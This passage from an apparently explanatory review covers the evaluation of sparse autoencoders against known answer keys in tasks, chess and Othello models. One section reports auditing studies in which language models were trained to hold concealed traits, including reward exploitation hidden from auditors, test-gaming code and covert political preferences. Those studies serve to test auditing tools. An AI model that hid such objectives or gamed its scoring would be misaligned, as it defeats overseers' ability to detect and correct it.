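| Country | 57 (67) | 53 (65) | 49 (56) | 49 (57) |
| Language | 62 (70) | 54 (58) | 53 (59) | 45 (56) |

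On average, neurons scored higher than SAE latents on all eight variables, and again on all eight in Llama-3.1-8B. The gaps across the two models ranged from 1 to 14 points. At the best layer, latents scored higher in only three of the sixteen comparisons, each time by one point.

High scores for swapping the whole vector in the last layer mean little, because the model is about to output the letter and the swap is bound to change it. The country scores are also less impressive than they look, because an intervention that did nothing would score about 50%. Half of the questions about cities concern a different attribute from the one being swapped, so their answers should stay the same. SAE latents averaged 49%.

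The comparison with neurons shows that the SAEs did not make these variables easier to isolate, even with labels to help choose the latents. Neurons aren't necessarily easier to understand, though, because the mask can combine many neurons that each respond to several things, and the score doesn't measure whether a person could interpret them.

The carry results suggest that the answer key itself may be wrong. Mueller and colleagues consider the Gemma results no better than chance and suggest that the model may not have a carry variable. In Llama, their methods at first seemed to find a carry variable when tested on pairs of sums that differed in whether they needed a carry but whose addends had the same tens digits. In such pairs, the carry also determines the tens digit of the answer, so the intervention may have swapped that digit instead. On randomly chosen pairs, the methods failed completely.

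The inputs and their correct answers are known, but the flow chart is a hypothesis about how the model solves the task. A high score supports that hypothesis, while a low score may mean that the SAE is poor or that the model solves the task differently. The score also covers only the latents selected for these few variables, not the rest of the dictionary.

Later work also made the supervised reference harder to interpret. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results from a competition based on MIB. Only one team entered the track on causal variables, and it submitted two non-linear extensions of DAS and no SAE method. Both extensions raised the average country score in Llama from 58 to 70. This widened the gap between SAEs and the best supervised method, although the SAEs had not changed.

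Arad and colleagues caution that a flexible supervised method may find almost any variable, including one that the model does not have. In that case, the method has learned to compute the variable itself. The higher scores therefore need further checks before anyone can treat them as a better key to the model's own features.

### Finding a trait that someone planted

Another way to obtain an answer key is to train a language model to have a hidden trait and ask investigators who don't know the trait to find it. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) did this with human teams. The model had learned to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal this, and three of the four teams discovered this behavior. Four teams are too few to measure the value of one tool, and people who have learned the answer can't repeat the exercise.

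In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent that could start afresh each time. They planted 14 traits in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a hidden preference for Russia's interests, and scepticism about AI regulation. They made four models with each trait, 56 in total. Two of the four learned the trait from example conversations, and the other two from documents describing a model that had it. The researchers also trained both models in each pair not to admit the trait, using a different method for each.

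The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. In each condition, it could chat with the model and use one extra tool. It ended each run with ten guesses at the trait, and the run counted as a success if another model judged that any of them matched. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

The SAE tool used a public SAE from the interpretability company Goodfire, along with written descriptions of its latents. It recorded the 50 strongest latents at each token of 50 fixed prompts. Another model then removed latents that concerned only low-level matters such as syntax, and discarded tokens whose remaining latents had no common theme. The agent received the remaining descriptions.

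### What the SAE added

The agent found the trait in 35.5% of runs without an extra tool. The best tools wrote many varied prompts and returned the model's responses. One of them, which had the model continue ordinary text outside the chat format, raised the success rate to 58.0%. SAEs helped little with any of the four kinds of model.

The SAE did help in one case. On one of the models trained on documents, the agent identified scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs without tools and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. The SAE tool showed latents for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. But three other tools did better, with 14 or 15 successes. Sheshadri and colleagues had also used this trait when developing their tools and choosing the SAE's filter threshold, so the result may overstate how well the tool works on an unfamiliar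 trait.

In another model, the trait was writing code that passed specific tests without solving the problem. The SAE tool showed the agent a latent for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general coding questions and missed the trait. The latent was a relevant clue, so the failure was partly the agent's, and a more capable investigator might have succeeded with the same dictionary.

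The fixed prompts may also have kept useful latents from firing. One trait was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behave normally with everyone else. No tool that examined the model's internals helped with this trait. If none of the prompts involved such a researcher, the relevant latents may not have fired, however good the dictionary was.

### Why one trait cannot grade a dictionary

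The planted trait is a known behaviour, and Sheshadri and colleagues confirmed that every model showed it more strongly than the original Llama. But nobody knows whether the model represents the trait as one feature, as several, or as a change in how it uses features it already had. There is no planted direction to compare with a latent, and no list of inputs on which a latent for the trait should fire.

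The SAE was also trained on the original model, before the researchers added the trait. It could represent scepticism about AI regulation with existing latents for regulation and criticism, but if the extra training created a new direction, the SAE could not have learned it.

A success therefore shows that the dictionary, its written descriptions, the filters and the investigator together produced a useful lead. One helpful latent can be enough, even if the SAE missed or mixed thousands of other features. We learn just as little about those features from a failure, because the investigator was not looking for them.

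It is also unclear how well planted traits represent those that arise in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning tends to change a small and easily interpreted part of a model's representations, which could make planted traits easier to find. The original Llama also had quirks of its own, and an agent that correctly identified one would receive no credit because the answer key contained only the planted trait.

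## Chess and Othello models graded by the state of the board

A board game gives an investigator hundreds of facts to look for, compared with one for a planted trait, because the rules determine where every piece stands after every move. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used these facts to grade more than 500 SAEs for each of two small language models, one trained on chess and the other on Othello.

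### Two models that see only the moves

The models have the same architecture, with eight layers and 512 activations per token. Li and colleagues had trained the Othello model, OthelloGPT, on 20 million games in which a program chose legal moves at random. Each token names the square where a player puts a disc. A move also flips any line of the opponent's discs that it traps, so a disc can change colour many times without its square appearing in the transcript again.

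Karvonen had trained the chess model, ChessGPT, on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. Its input is ordinary chess notation, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", with one character per token. Both models learn only to predict the next token, and neither receives the position of the pieces.

Predicting moves well seems to require knowing the state of the board. In a blog post, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, Karvonen reports that ChessGPT's moves are legal 99.8% of the time and OthelloGPT's 99.99%, although there are far too many possible games to memorise. Linear probes can also read almost the whole board from the activations, and researchers have used the probes' directions to change the models' moves. Karvonen considers it reasonable to assume that the models track the board, but not certain that they do. There is a separate dispute about whether OthelloGPT represents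 the board the way people describe it.

OthelloGPT also seems to encode the board linearly in only one set of directions. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), a probe identified the state of a square as empty, mine or theirs with 99.4% accuracy. After the researchers removed the probe's directions from the activations and trained a new probe, the new probe's accuracy was 33%, which is chance. If an SAE loses those directions, there is therefore no other linear copy of the board state for it to capture.

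Karvonen and colleagues trained their SAEs on the residual stream after the sixth layer, using 300 million tokens for each. The dictionaries had 4,096 or 8,192 latents.

Probes work on these models only when the labels distinguish the current player's pieces from the opponent's, rather than white from black, because the models represent the board from the point of view of whoever moves next. Karvonen and colleagues therefore graded the SAEs only at points where White was about to move, so the white pieces were always the current player's. In chess notation, these points are the periods after the move numbers. Grading there also avoids half-written moves, for which the correct board is unclear.

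### The answer key

The ground truth consists of board-state properties, which are yes-or-no facts that a program can check. Chess has 768 properties, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares. Othello has 128, one for each of the two kinds of disc on each of the 64 squares.

Karvonen and colleagues also chose chess properties that matter for strategy or for finding legal moves. Twelve are single facts, such as whether White is in check, whether White may still castle, or whether there is a pin, meaning a piece that cannot move without exposing its king to capture. Two more, whether the opponent threatens a square and whether White can legally move there, have a separate version for each square. The list draws on earlier research into the chess program AlphaZero. There is no strategy list for OthelloGPT because it learned from random moves.

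### Coverage and board reconstruction

Both scores turn a latent into a yes-or-no detector. If $z_j^{\max}$ is the highest value of latent $j$ in a large sample, the latent counts as on when its value exceeds a fraction $t$ of that maximum:

$$\phi_{j,t}(x) = 1 \ \text{ if } \ z_j(x) > t \cdot z_j^{\max}, \ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Karvonen and colleagues tried ten values of $t$, from 0 to 0.9. The best was usually 0.2 or lower.

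*Coverage* measures whether each property has a latent of its own. For every property $g$ in the list $G$, it takes the F1 score of the best single latent, and then averages over properties:

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \max_{t}\, \max_{j}\; F_1(\phi_{j,t};\, g)$$

*Board reconstruction* measures how much of the board one can work out from all the latents together. On a set of training games, the researchers find every property that each latent detects with a precision of at least 0.95. On new games, they predict that a property is true whenever at least one of its precise latents is on:

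$$\hat{g}_t(x) = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \phi_{j,t}(x) = 1 \ \text{ for any } j \text{ with training precision} \geq 0.95 \text{ for } g$$

They then compare the predicted board $\hat{b}_t(x)$, which contains all these predictions, with the true board $b(x)$ and average the F1 score over the positions in the test set $D$:

$$\text{Reconstruction} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \max_{t}\; F_1\big(\hat{b}_t(x);\, b(x)\big)$$

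As printed, these formulas use the best threshold for each property or position separately. The accompanying explanations instead describe trying each threshold on the whole test and keeping the best result, which always gives an equal or lower score.

The two scores can differ greatly. Suppose a knight stands on f3 in 100 positions, and five latents each fire on a separate 20 of them and nowhere else. Each latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2, so its F1, and therefore the property's coverage, is 0.33. Together, the latents detect the knight in all 100 positions with no false positives, so the reconstruction F1 is 1.0.

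Karvonen describes a similar case in ChessGPT, where a latent fires almost only when a white knight is on f3. When its value is above half its maximum, there is also a 98% chance of a black bishop on g4. Such a latent is precise for both pieces but misses many positions that contain just one of them. A commenter suggested that this latent might represent a particular opening.

Coverage can also be higher than reconstruction. A latent with a precision and recall of 0.9 contributes 0.9 to coverage but nothing to reconstruction, because its precision is below the cut-off. Even latents that meet the cut-off can produce a poor reconstruction if their mistakes differ. If five latents fire on the same 19 correct positions and each also fires on a different wrong position, each has a precision of 0.95. Together they have 19 correct detections and 5 false ones, for a precision of 0.79.

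Karvonen required precision but not recall, partly because of research on human players. Chess experts remember realistic positions much better than random arrangements of pieces, which suggests that they store familiar patterns, and a model might do the same. An earlier study of OthelloGPT required both precision and recall from a single latent, and found detectors for only 33 of 192 square states. Karvonen acknowledges that the precision cut-off of 0.95 is arbitrary.

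### Scores for the trained models

The table gives the best score that any SAE achieved, alongside linear probes and SAEs trained on copies of the models with random weights.

| | Linear probe | SAE, trained model | SAE, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess coverage | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Chess reconstruction | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Othello coverage | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Othello reconstruction | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

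SAEs can therefore recover most of the board without labels, but seldom with one latent per piece. This is consistent with the toy models, in which a latent for a combination of features lowers the sparsity penalty. An Othello position with 40 discs needs 40 latents if each disc has its own, but far fewer if each latent represents a common group of discs.

The gap between the SAEs and the probes has two possible causes. The SAEs may have lost information about the board, as Karvonen and colleagues suggest. The reconstruction rule may also miss some of the board information in the latents, because it ignores any latent with a precision below 0.95 and doesn't weigh uncertain latents against one another. The team cautions that another rule could give qualitatively different results. Training a linear probe on the latents would help separate the two causes.

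The 2024 Othello coverage figure of 0.52 is probably too low. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) ran the same tests in *From States to Dynamics* and found that the Othello calculation divides by 192 properties but doesn't grade the 64 for empty squares. Only the other 128 can score above zero, so the maximum coverage is 0.667. If the 2024 figure has the same problem, dividing by 128 would raise it to 0.78.

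The score for the random model suggests that the published coverage is averaged over 192 properties instead of 128. Over a whole game, a typical square holds a given player's disc about a quarter of the time. A latent that is always on has a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 1 for that property, so its F1 is 0.4. Dividing the sum of these scores by 192 instead of 128 lowers the average to 0.27, which is the published coverage for random weights. The probe's 0.99 can't be on this scale, so the published table exaggerates the gap between probes and SAEs in Othello.

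The chess scores are also inconsistent, for no stated reason. For piece positions, the best SAE has a reconstruction score of 0.85 and a coverage of 0.48 in the main table, but 0.67 and 0.41 in an appendix. The scores below for individual strategy properties come from the same appendix, so they may also be lower than the best the team obtained.

### Ruling out surface information

A latent can predict the board without reflecting any knowledge of it. Early in a chess game, for example, most pieces are still on their starting squares, so a latent that responds to the beginning of the transcript predicts many of their positions correctly.

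Karvonen and colleagues therefore left out pieces on their starting squares. To show why this mattered, they tested an SAE on the first layer of ChessGPT, where probes find very little information about the board. The SAE's reconstruction score was 0.52 when they included these pieces and 0.01 when they left them out. The linear probe's F1 fell only from 0.99 to 0.98 when they left out both these pieces and empty squares.

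The model with random weights is a second control. It has the same architecture and receives the same transcripts, but has learned nothing about chess. Its near-zero reconstruction scores show that piece positions are not simply available in the input for any SAE to find. The file names in *chess saes*, the team's public collection, suggest that the random chess model was probably tested with standard SAEs only. The gap between 0.01 and 0.85 is far too large for the choice of SAE to matter.

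For the strategy properties, the random model does much better.

| Property | Probe | Coverage | Coverage, random weights | Reconstruction | Reconstruction, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| En passant capture available | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| White has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| White may still castle | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
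| Squares under threat | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| White can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Pin | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The coverage of 0.96 for White's queen is only slightly above the 0.93 that an SAE reaches on a model with random weights. Queens tend to be captured as the game goes on, so the move number is a good predictor of whether the queen is still on the board. Castling is also easy to detect because it has its own symbol in the notation.

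The score of 0.54 for whether White can give check is equally uninformative. If White can give check in 35% of positions, a latent that is always on has an F1 of 0.52, the same as the best latent for the random model. The probe has an F1 of 0.93 on the trained model, so ChessGPT has linearly readable information about possible checks, but no single latent captures it well.

En passant is much better evidence. This capture is legal only on the move after an opposing pawn advances two squares and lands beside one's own pawn. It is rare, and the random model is almost no help in detecting it, yet one latent detects it with an F1 of 0.90.

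Comparison with a random model does not reveal every shortcut. Chess notation marks a check with a plus sign, as in "Bxc3+", and when Black gives check, the sign comes just before the next move number. A trained model can detect that White is in check by carrying this sign forward, without working out which pieces attack the king. The random model has not learned to do this, so its low score does not rule out the shortcut. The perfect coverage for check is therefore weak evidence that the latent tracks the board.

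Low scores also need a control. Probes have an F1 below 0.95 on 6 of the 15 groups of properties in the appendix, including pins and forks (one piece attacking two valuable pieces at once). Karvonen and colleagues conclude that ChessGPT does not represent these properties linearly and may not represent them at all. So an SAE with a coverage of 0.33 for pins may have missed very little of what ChessGPT represents.

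### Training with p-annealing

Karvonen and colleagues used the scores to test a new training method, *p-annealing*. It replaces the L1 penalty with

$$S_p(z) = \sum_{j} z_j^{\,p}$$

and lowers $p$ during training. At $p = 1$ this is the L1 penalty. As $p$ approaches 0, every active latent adds nearly the same amount whatever its value, so the penalty approaches a count of active latents.

Suppose an SAE can use either one latent with a value of 4 or two latents with a value of 2 each. The L1 penalty is 4 in both cases. At $p = 0.2$, the penalty is about 1.32 for one latent and 2.30 for two, so it favors using one. A low $p$ also reduces shrinkage, because the penalty falls less when an active latent is made weaker. Lowering a latent from 4 to 3 reduces the L1 penalty by 1, but reduces the penalty at $p = 0.2$ by only about 0.07.

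Training with a low $p$ from the start works poorly because the loss has many local optima where the SAE can get stuck. Karvonen and colleagues saw this in early experiments, so they kept $p$ at 1 for the first 10,000 of roughly 36,600 training steps and then lowered it steadily to 0.2.

Changing $p$ also changes the size of the penalty, so they adjusted its coefficient to compensate. At each step $s$, they used the latents' values on recent batches to set

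$$\lambda_{s+1} = \lambda_s\, \frac{\sum_x \sum_j z_j(x)^{p_s}}{\sum_x \sum_j z_j(x)^{p_{s+1}}}$$

This keeps the total penalty roughly constant as $p$ falls, so the pressure shifts towards using fewer latents without a sudden change in strength.

SAEs with p-annealing consistently did better than standard L1 SAEs and had about the same coverage as Gated SAEs, which need 50% more computation to process each activation. The team also combined p-annealing with the Gated design. These results don't establish how the method ranks on ordinary language models.

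P-annealing does not remove the incentive to combine features, and may strengthen it. In the toy model of colours and shapes, the L1 penalty for a red circle is 2 with separate latents and 1.41 with one diagonal latent. At $p = 0.2$ the penalties are 2 and 1.07. The higher coverage in chess shows that this incentive did not outweigh the method's benefits there, but Karvonen and colleagues did not test whether p-annealing changed how often latents stood for combinations of pieces.

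### Differences that the usual measures missed

Researchers usually compare SAEs by L0 and a measure of how well the model works with the reconstructed activations. Karvonen and colleagues used *loss recovered*:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H_{\text{SAE}} - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal prediction loss, $H_{\text{SAE}}$ is its loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and $H_0$ is its loss when zeros replace the activation. A value of 1 means the reconstruction does not worsen the model's predictions.

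SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents performed equally well on these two older measures, but the wider SAEs scored higher on coverage and board reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues had expected more latents to help, and they present the higher scores as progress that the older measures could not detect.

Part of the improvement may come from how the scores work. Coverage uses the best latent for each property, and a dictionary twice as wide has twice as many candidates. Reconstruction favors narrow latents, because a latent that fires only on a specific arrangement can easily reach a precision of 0.95. Testing both widths on the random model would help show how much of the gain comes from the scoring.

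The new scores also distinguished p-annealing from Gated training in some comparisons where the older measures showed little difference. But at similar coverage, Gated SAEs sometimes had higher loss recovered than SAEs trained with p-annealing. The choice between them depends on whether preserving the model's predictions or isolating pieces on squares matters more to the researcher.

The new measures, coverage and reconstruction, were highest for SAEs at the bend in the curve of loss recovered against L0, where adding active latents starts to bring little improvement. These SAEs also looked most coherent when the team inspected them by hand. L0 and loss recovered were therefore useful for finding this region, though they could not rank the SAEs within it.

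### Limitations of the answer key

Karvonen and colleagues point out that the scores apply only to chess and Othello, and that researchers chose the properties using their own knowledge of the games. The scores also do not measure whether the latents are useful for another interpretability task.

In his blog post, Karvonen adds that nobody knows the highest coverage a good SAE should reach. If ChessGPT stores common groups of pieces as single features, an SAE that found those features would have coverage well below 1. Raising coverage would then move the dictionary away from the model's own features. Reconstruction penalizes such groups less, but it cannot show whether a group is the model's feature or a side effect of the sparsity penalty.

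The researchers also did not measure how easily a person could understand the latents. A latent can identify five pieces with high precision and still fire on a set of positions that nobody can describe. Karvonen expected chess to resemble language more than Othello does, because people played the chess games and some chess concepts are common while others are rare, but he cautioned that lessons from either model might not transfer to language models.

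### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later SAE designs have not clearly improved on the 2024 scores. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared Matryoshka, L1, p-annealing, Gated and TopK SAEs on ChessGPT. The best scores were similar for all five. Matryoshka SAEs did about as well as the others up to an L0 of 150 and somewhat worse above it. In the synthetic tests, Matryoshka had come first in one comparison and last in another.

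The paper suggests that ChessGPT's small size may explain the decline, since 150 active latents is a large number for a 512-dimensional space. But every design scored best with fewer active latents, so the model's size does not explain why Matryoshka had no advantage at those lower counts. Either Matryoshka's nested groups do not help with facts about a board, or the two scores do not detect the benefit.

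Cao and colleagues made a broader comparison on OthelloGPT. They started with 516 SAEs, kept the half with 8,192 latents, and chose the one with an L0 closest to 219 from each of eight types. Five of the eight came from Karvonen and colleagues' collection. Reconstruction scores ranged from 0.464 to 0.938, so the design mattered a great deal even at similar sparsity. Across all the SAEs with 8,192 latents, coverage reached only about 0.5 on the scale with a maximum of 0.667.

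The top reconstruction score of 0.938 is slightly below the 0.95 from 2024, but the figures are not strictly comparable. Cao and colleagues chose each SAE for its sparsity rather than its score, and they calculated one F1 over all squares and positions, whereas the 2024 formula averages a separate F1 for each position. Reconstruction scores in Othello were already too close to 1 to leave much room for improvement.

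Unlike the 2024 study, Cao and colleagues also applied the latents to a task, detecting illegal moves. They replaced moves in legal games with illegal ones and scored each move by how much the activations changed from one token to the next. With the original activations, an illegal move scored higher than a legal one in about 68% of random pairs. With the latents of a Gated SAE, the figure was about 75%. Several other SAEs also beat the original activations, but Cao and colleagues do not report whether SAEs with better board scores were better at detecting illegal moves.

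Some of the best coverage now comes from a model's own neurons. In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained chess models of different widths and measured the coverage of the neurons in the sixth layer. A model with 8,192 neurons in that layer scored 0.53, while a narrower model with an SAE of 4,096 latents scored 0.45. Yang and colleagues report about the same total number of parameters in both cases. Making the neurons fire more sparsely usually raised coverage, though not at the most extreme settings.

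The two scores don't directly compare SAEs with neurons, since they come from different models and the wider model has twice as many units to choose from. But the result agrees with those on *MIB*, where individual neurons isolated known variables at least as well as latents on average. Karvonen had also found that neurons in OthelloGPT did surprisingly well on both board scores, although SAEs were better at reconstruction.

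*Playing Dumb* (2026) adapts the approach to another chess model, Maia-2, which learned from human games at a range of skill levels. It trains SAEs with 16,384 latents and grades them on 93 chess properties, but uses the area under the ROC curve instead of F1. This area is the chance that a latent has a higher value on a random position with the property than on a random position without it. For a rare property, that chance can be high even when most of the positions where the latent fires lack the property, so the results cannot be compared with coverage.

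## Two disputes over whether the answer key was right

When no latent in an SAE detects a knight on f3, either the SAE has missed one of the model's features or the model has no such feature. The coverage score is equally low in both cases. Researchers have argued about this for OthelloGPT since 2022, and the first answer key described the discs differently from how the model represents them. The second dispute concerns methods that split a network's weights instead of its activations. These decompositions scored well, and doubts about the answer key came later.

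### Black and white, or mine and yours

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained OthelloGPT and tried to read the board from its activations. Their probes classified each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares at every layer, not much better than their 27% to 29% error on a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes, which have a hidden layer, reduced the error to 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board nonlinearly.

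Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" for discs belonging to the player about to move and "yours" for the opponent's. Linear probes then reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% for black and white. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, reported almost the same accuracy, and their linear probes worked even on a one-layer model.

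A little algebra explains the difference. Let $m$ be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. Let $t$ be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. If +1 stands for black and −1 for white, the disc's colour is

$$c = m \cdot t$$

A linear probe can only add up what it reads from the activations, and no weighted sum of $m$ and $t$ gives their product. A probe with a hidden layer can multiply $m$ and $t$ itself, so the nonlinear probes succeeded partly by computing the colour from these two simpler facts.

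The scores fit this explanation. On average over a game, about 53% of squares are empty. A probe that recognized every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 76% of the time, and the linear colour probes in the two papers scored between 75% and 80%.

Suppose an SAE had learned a perfect latent for "my disc is on D3", and somebody graded it as a detector of black discs. If D3 is black in a quarter of positions and white in another quarter, and each player is about to move in half of all positions, the latent fires on a quarter of positions, and the disc is black in only half of those. Its precision and recall are both 0.5, so its F1 is 0.5, while a latent that is always on would score 0.4. The latent would not count towards the board reconstruction score, because its precision is below 0.95. A dictionary with a perfect latent like this for every disc could therefore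 get a reconstruction score of zero. Karvonen and colleagues avoided this by grading only positions where White was about to move, where the two labellings agree.

Interventions did not expose the mistake. Li and colleagues had adjusted the activations until their nonlinear probe showed one changed square, then compared the model's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the changed board. The average number of errors was 0.12, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. On boards that no legal game can reach, it was 0.06. But the player about to move is fixed in any single position, so turning a black disc white is the same edit as switching it between "mine" and "yours". The experiment was therefore good evidence that the model used the information, but it could not show which labels suited the model.

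Nanda and colleagues got a slightly lower error, 0.10, by adding one fixed direction for each change at every layer. They could also erase a disc, with an average error of 0.02. Their directions had the same meaning on both players' turns, which is the better argument for the new labels.

They also found that the model represents which discs the last move flipped, which a list of squares leaves out. A linear probe could identify these discs with an F1 of up to 0.97. Subtracting the direction for a flipped disc reduced the errors against the edited board from 1.69 to 0.49, so the model uses this information too. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) describes SAE features for the stability of a disc, meaning whether the opponent can still flip it. A latent that correctly represents either property could still receive no credit when graded against a board key.

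### Nine features out of 180

A study posted on the forum LessWrong in 2024 used the corrected labels, and its SAE still did very badly. The researchers trained their own OthelloGPT and fitted probes for 192 properties, each a combination of a square and a state (empty, own disc or enemy disc). They counted a property as detectable if the area under the ROC curve was above 0.9. The probes passed this threshold for 180 properties, but not for the 12 that concern the four central squares. The researchers also trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on layer 6 activations. Only 9 of the 180 properties had a latent that passed the same threshold.

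All nine concerned empty squares, which are easy to detect because a square stays empty until its token appears in the transcript. The best latent for a disc scored 0.86, and it detected a disc in a corner, where discs never change colour. Away from the corners, the best score for a disc was 0.83.

The researchers and their readers considered several explanations.

- The model was weak. It predicted illegal moves about 5% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the model of Li and colleagues, and the probes had an error of 10%. But another team reported very similar results for the original model at the same layer, so this was probably not the main cause.
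- The SAE was short of training. It saw about 21 million activations, counting repeats, while Karvonen and colleagues later used 300 million. Its encoder and decoder also shared the same weights.
- Layer 6 may be too late. Separating the encoder from the decoder and using earlier layers raised the count from 9 to 33. One commenter noted that legal moves matter more than individual squares near the end of the network.
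- The sparsity penalty may favour combinations, as in the toy models with colours and shapes. One latent fired when all five squares from F2 to F6 held white discs, and more weakly when the white discs ran from E2 to E6.

Like coverage, the threshold misses information spread across several latents. A latent that fires on a fifth of the positions with an enemy disc on D3, and on no others, has an area under the curve of only 0.2 + 0.8/2 = 0.6, even if four other latents cover the remaining four fifths.

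Most of the shortfall seems to have come from the SAE and the scoring, because Karvonen and colleagues later reconstructed the discs with an F1 of 0.95 using the same kind of labels. The comparison isn't exact, because they used latents in combination and did not grade empty squares, so the nine detectors of 2024 would have scored nothing on their test. Still, better training could hardly have raised the score so high if the model had not represented the squares at all.

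One commenter objected that researchers do not get to choose the terms a model uses to represent things. The reply was that a model might contain one set of features people understand and another they don't, and that an SAE could find interpretable latents in the second set while missing the first. This could also happen in a model where the missing features were very important. I think the reply is right about OthelloGPT. The interventions show that the square directions affect its moves, so an SAE that misses them has missed something the model uses. This does not mean that every good latent should correspond to a square.

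### A board computed from local rules

Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, asked how the model computes the board state. A program would replay the game one move at a time, but OthelloGPT has only eight layers and a game can last 60 moves. Lin and colleagues found evidence that the model instead combines many rules, each covering a small part of the board.

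They traced one such rule through the first two layers. If A4 has just been played and B4 and C4 are occupied, the model shifts its representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule is often right, but it also applies when B4 or C4 is "mine", and later layers have to correct the error. Probes on successive layers show many squares switching between "mine" and "theirs" before they settle.

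In the early layers, the model has only a provisional board, which can differ from the real one. A latent that tracked the provisional board exactly would have false positives and false negatives when graded against the real one. The problem is small at layer 6, where probes are over 99% accurate, and larger near the input, where they are about 91% accurate.

Lin and colleagues also studied how the model gets from the board to its moves. A move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, which can happen in 1,036 arrangements. The team found 610 neurons that each detect, with an F1 above 0.99, a group of arrangements that all make the same move legal. Switching off such neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the corresponding move by 1.5% on average and barely changed the others.

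A latent that tracks whether a move is legal could match one of the model's features perfectly and still get almost no credit under an answer key based on board states. For example, a latent might fire whenever G1 is a legal move, whether the trapped discs lie to the left, below or on a diagonal. When it fires, no square is certain to hold a disc of a particular colour, so its precision is low for every disc in the key. The only certain fact is that G1 is empty, and Karvonen and colleagues did not grade empty squares.

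*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* roughly estimates how much of the model such rules describe. Small decision trees, given facts about the board and the last move, predicted 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 with an $R^2$ above 0.7. The researchers then switched off the neurons associated with one arrangement that makes a move legal. Outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with that arrangement, compared with 0.76% of positions where a different arrangement made the same move legal. The effect is specific, but the move kept much of its probability in most positions, so the rules are not the whole mechanism.

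Lin and colleagues call their report interim and do not rule out that the model also has a compact algorithm. A commenter added that any algorithm would look like many local checks if a network ran all its steps in parallel. Whether the model has a compact algorithm matters less for grading than the fact that single squares and combinations of squares both occur in the same model.

The model may also depend less on the full board late in the game. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer from which they could read the whole board correctly with the first from which they could read the legal moves. From about move 30, they could often read the legal moves in an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. This was true even when they required only 90% of the squares to be right. Editing the board still changed the model's moves in these positions,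 so the model still used the board, but it seemed to have other ways of finding legal moves.

### Rules of the game as missing features

In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao and colleagues tested whether the activations also reflect the rules. They replaced moves in recorded games with three kinds of illegal move: moves to an occupied square, moves that trap nothing, and moves that only the opponent could have made. A linear probe distinguished legal moves from illegal ones with an area under the ROC curve of 0.94. Another probe, which also classified the kind of violation, was right 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

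Legality depends on both the move and the board before it, so a list of what stands on each square does not include it. But the case for including legality in the answer key is weaker than the case for including the squares. OthelloGPT was trained only on legal games, so a probe might separate illegal moves because they produce unusual activations, even if the model has no feature for legality. Cao and colleagues leave interventions on legality to future work.

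They did find that the model updates the squares as the rules require. They paired moves that flip exactly one disc with other legal moves in the same position that leave that disc alone. The probe's score for who owned the disc differed by about 14 logits between the two moves, a very large gap. This supports including the squares in the answer key.

The same list can suit one model and not another. Li and colleagues also trained a version of OthelloGPT on championship games. It predicted illegal moves 5% of the time, and even nonlinear probes misclassified at least 9% of the squares. Cao and colleagues cite a finding by Vafa and colleagues that this version can accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that leads to the same board. A low score on the championship model would therefore be much weaker evidence of a flaw in the SAE.

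For the model trained on random games, the squares are a correct but incomplete answer key. If the squares cannot be recovered from an SAE's latents, the SAE has failed at something. If recovering them takes many latents together, the SAE may have split the features badly, or it may have found combinations that the model itself uses.

### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

An SAE can show what a layer represents, but not which weights produced it. Parameter decomposition tries to split the weights themselves into mechanisms, where a mechanism is a part of the network's computation that it needs on some inputs and not on others. It writes the full set of weights $\theta$ as a sum:

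$$\theta = \sum_{c} P_c$$

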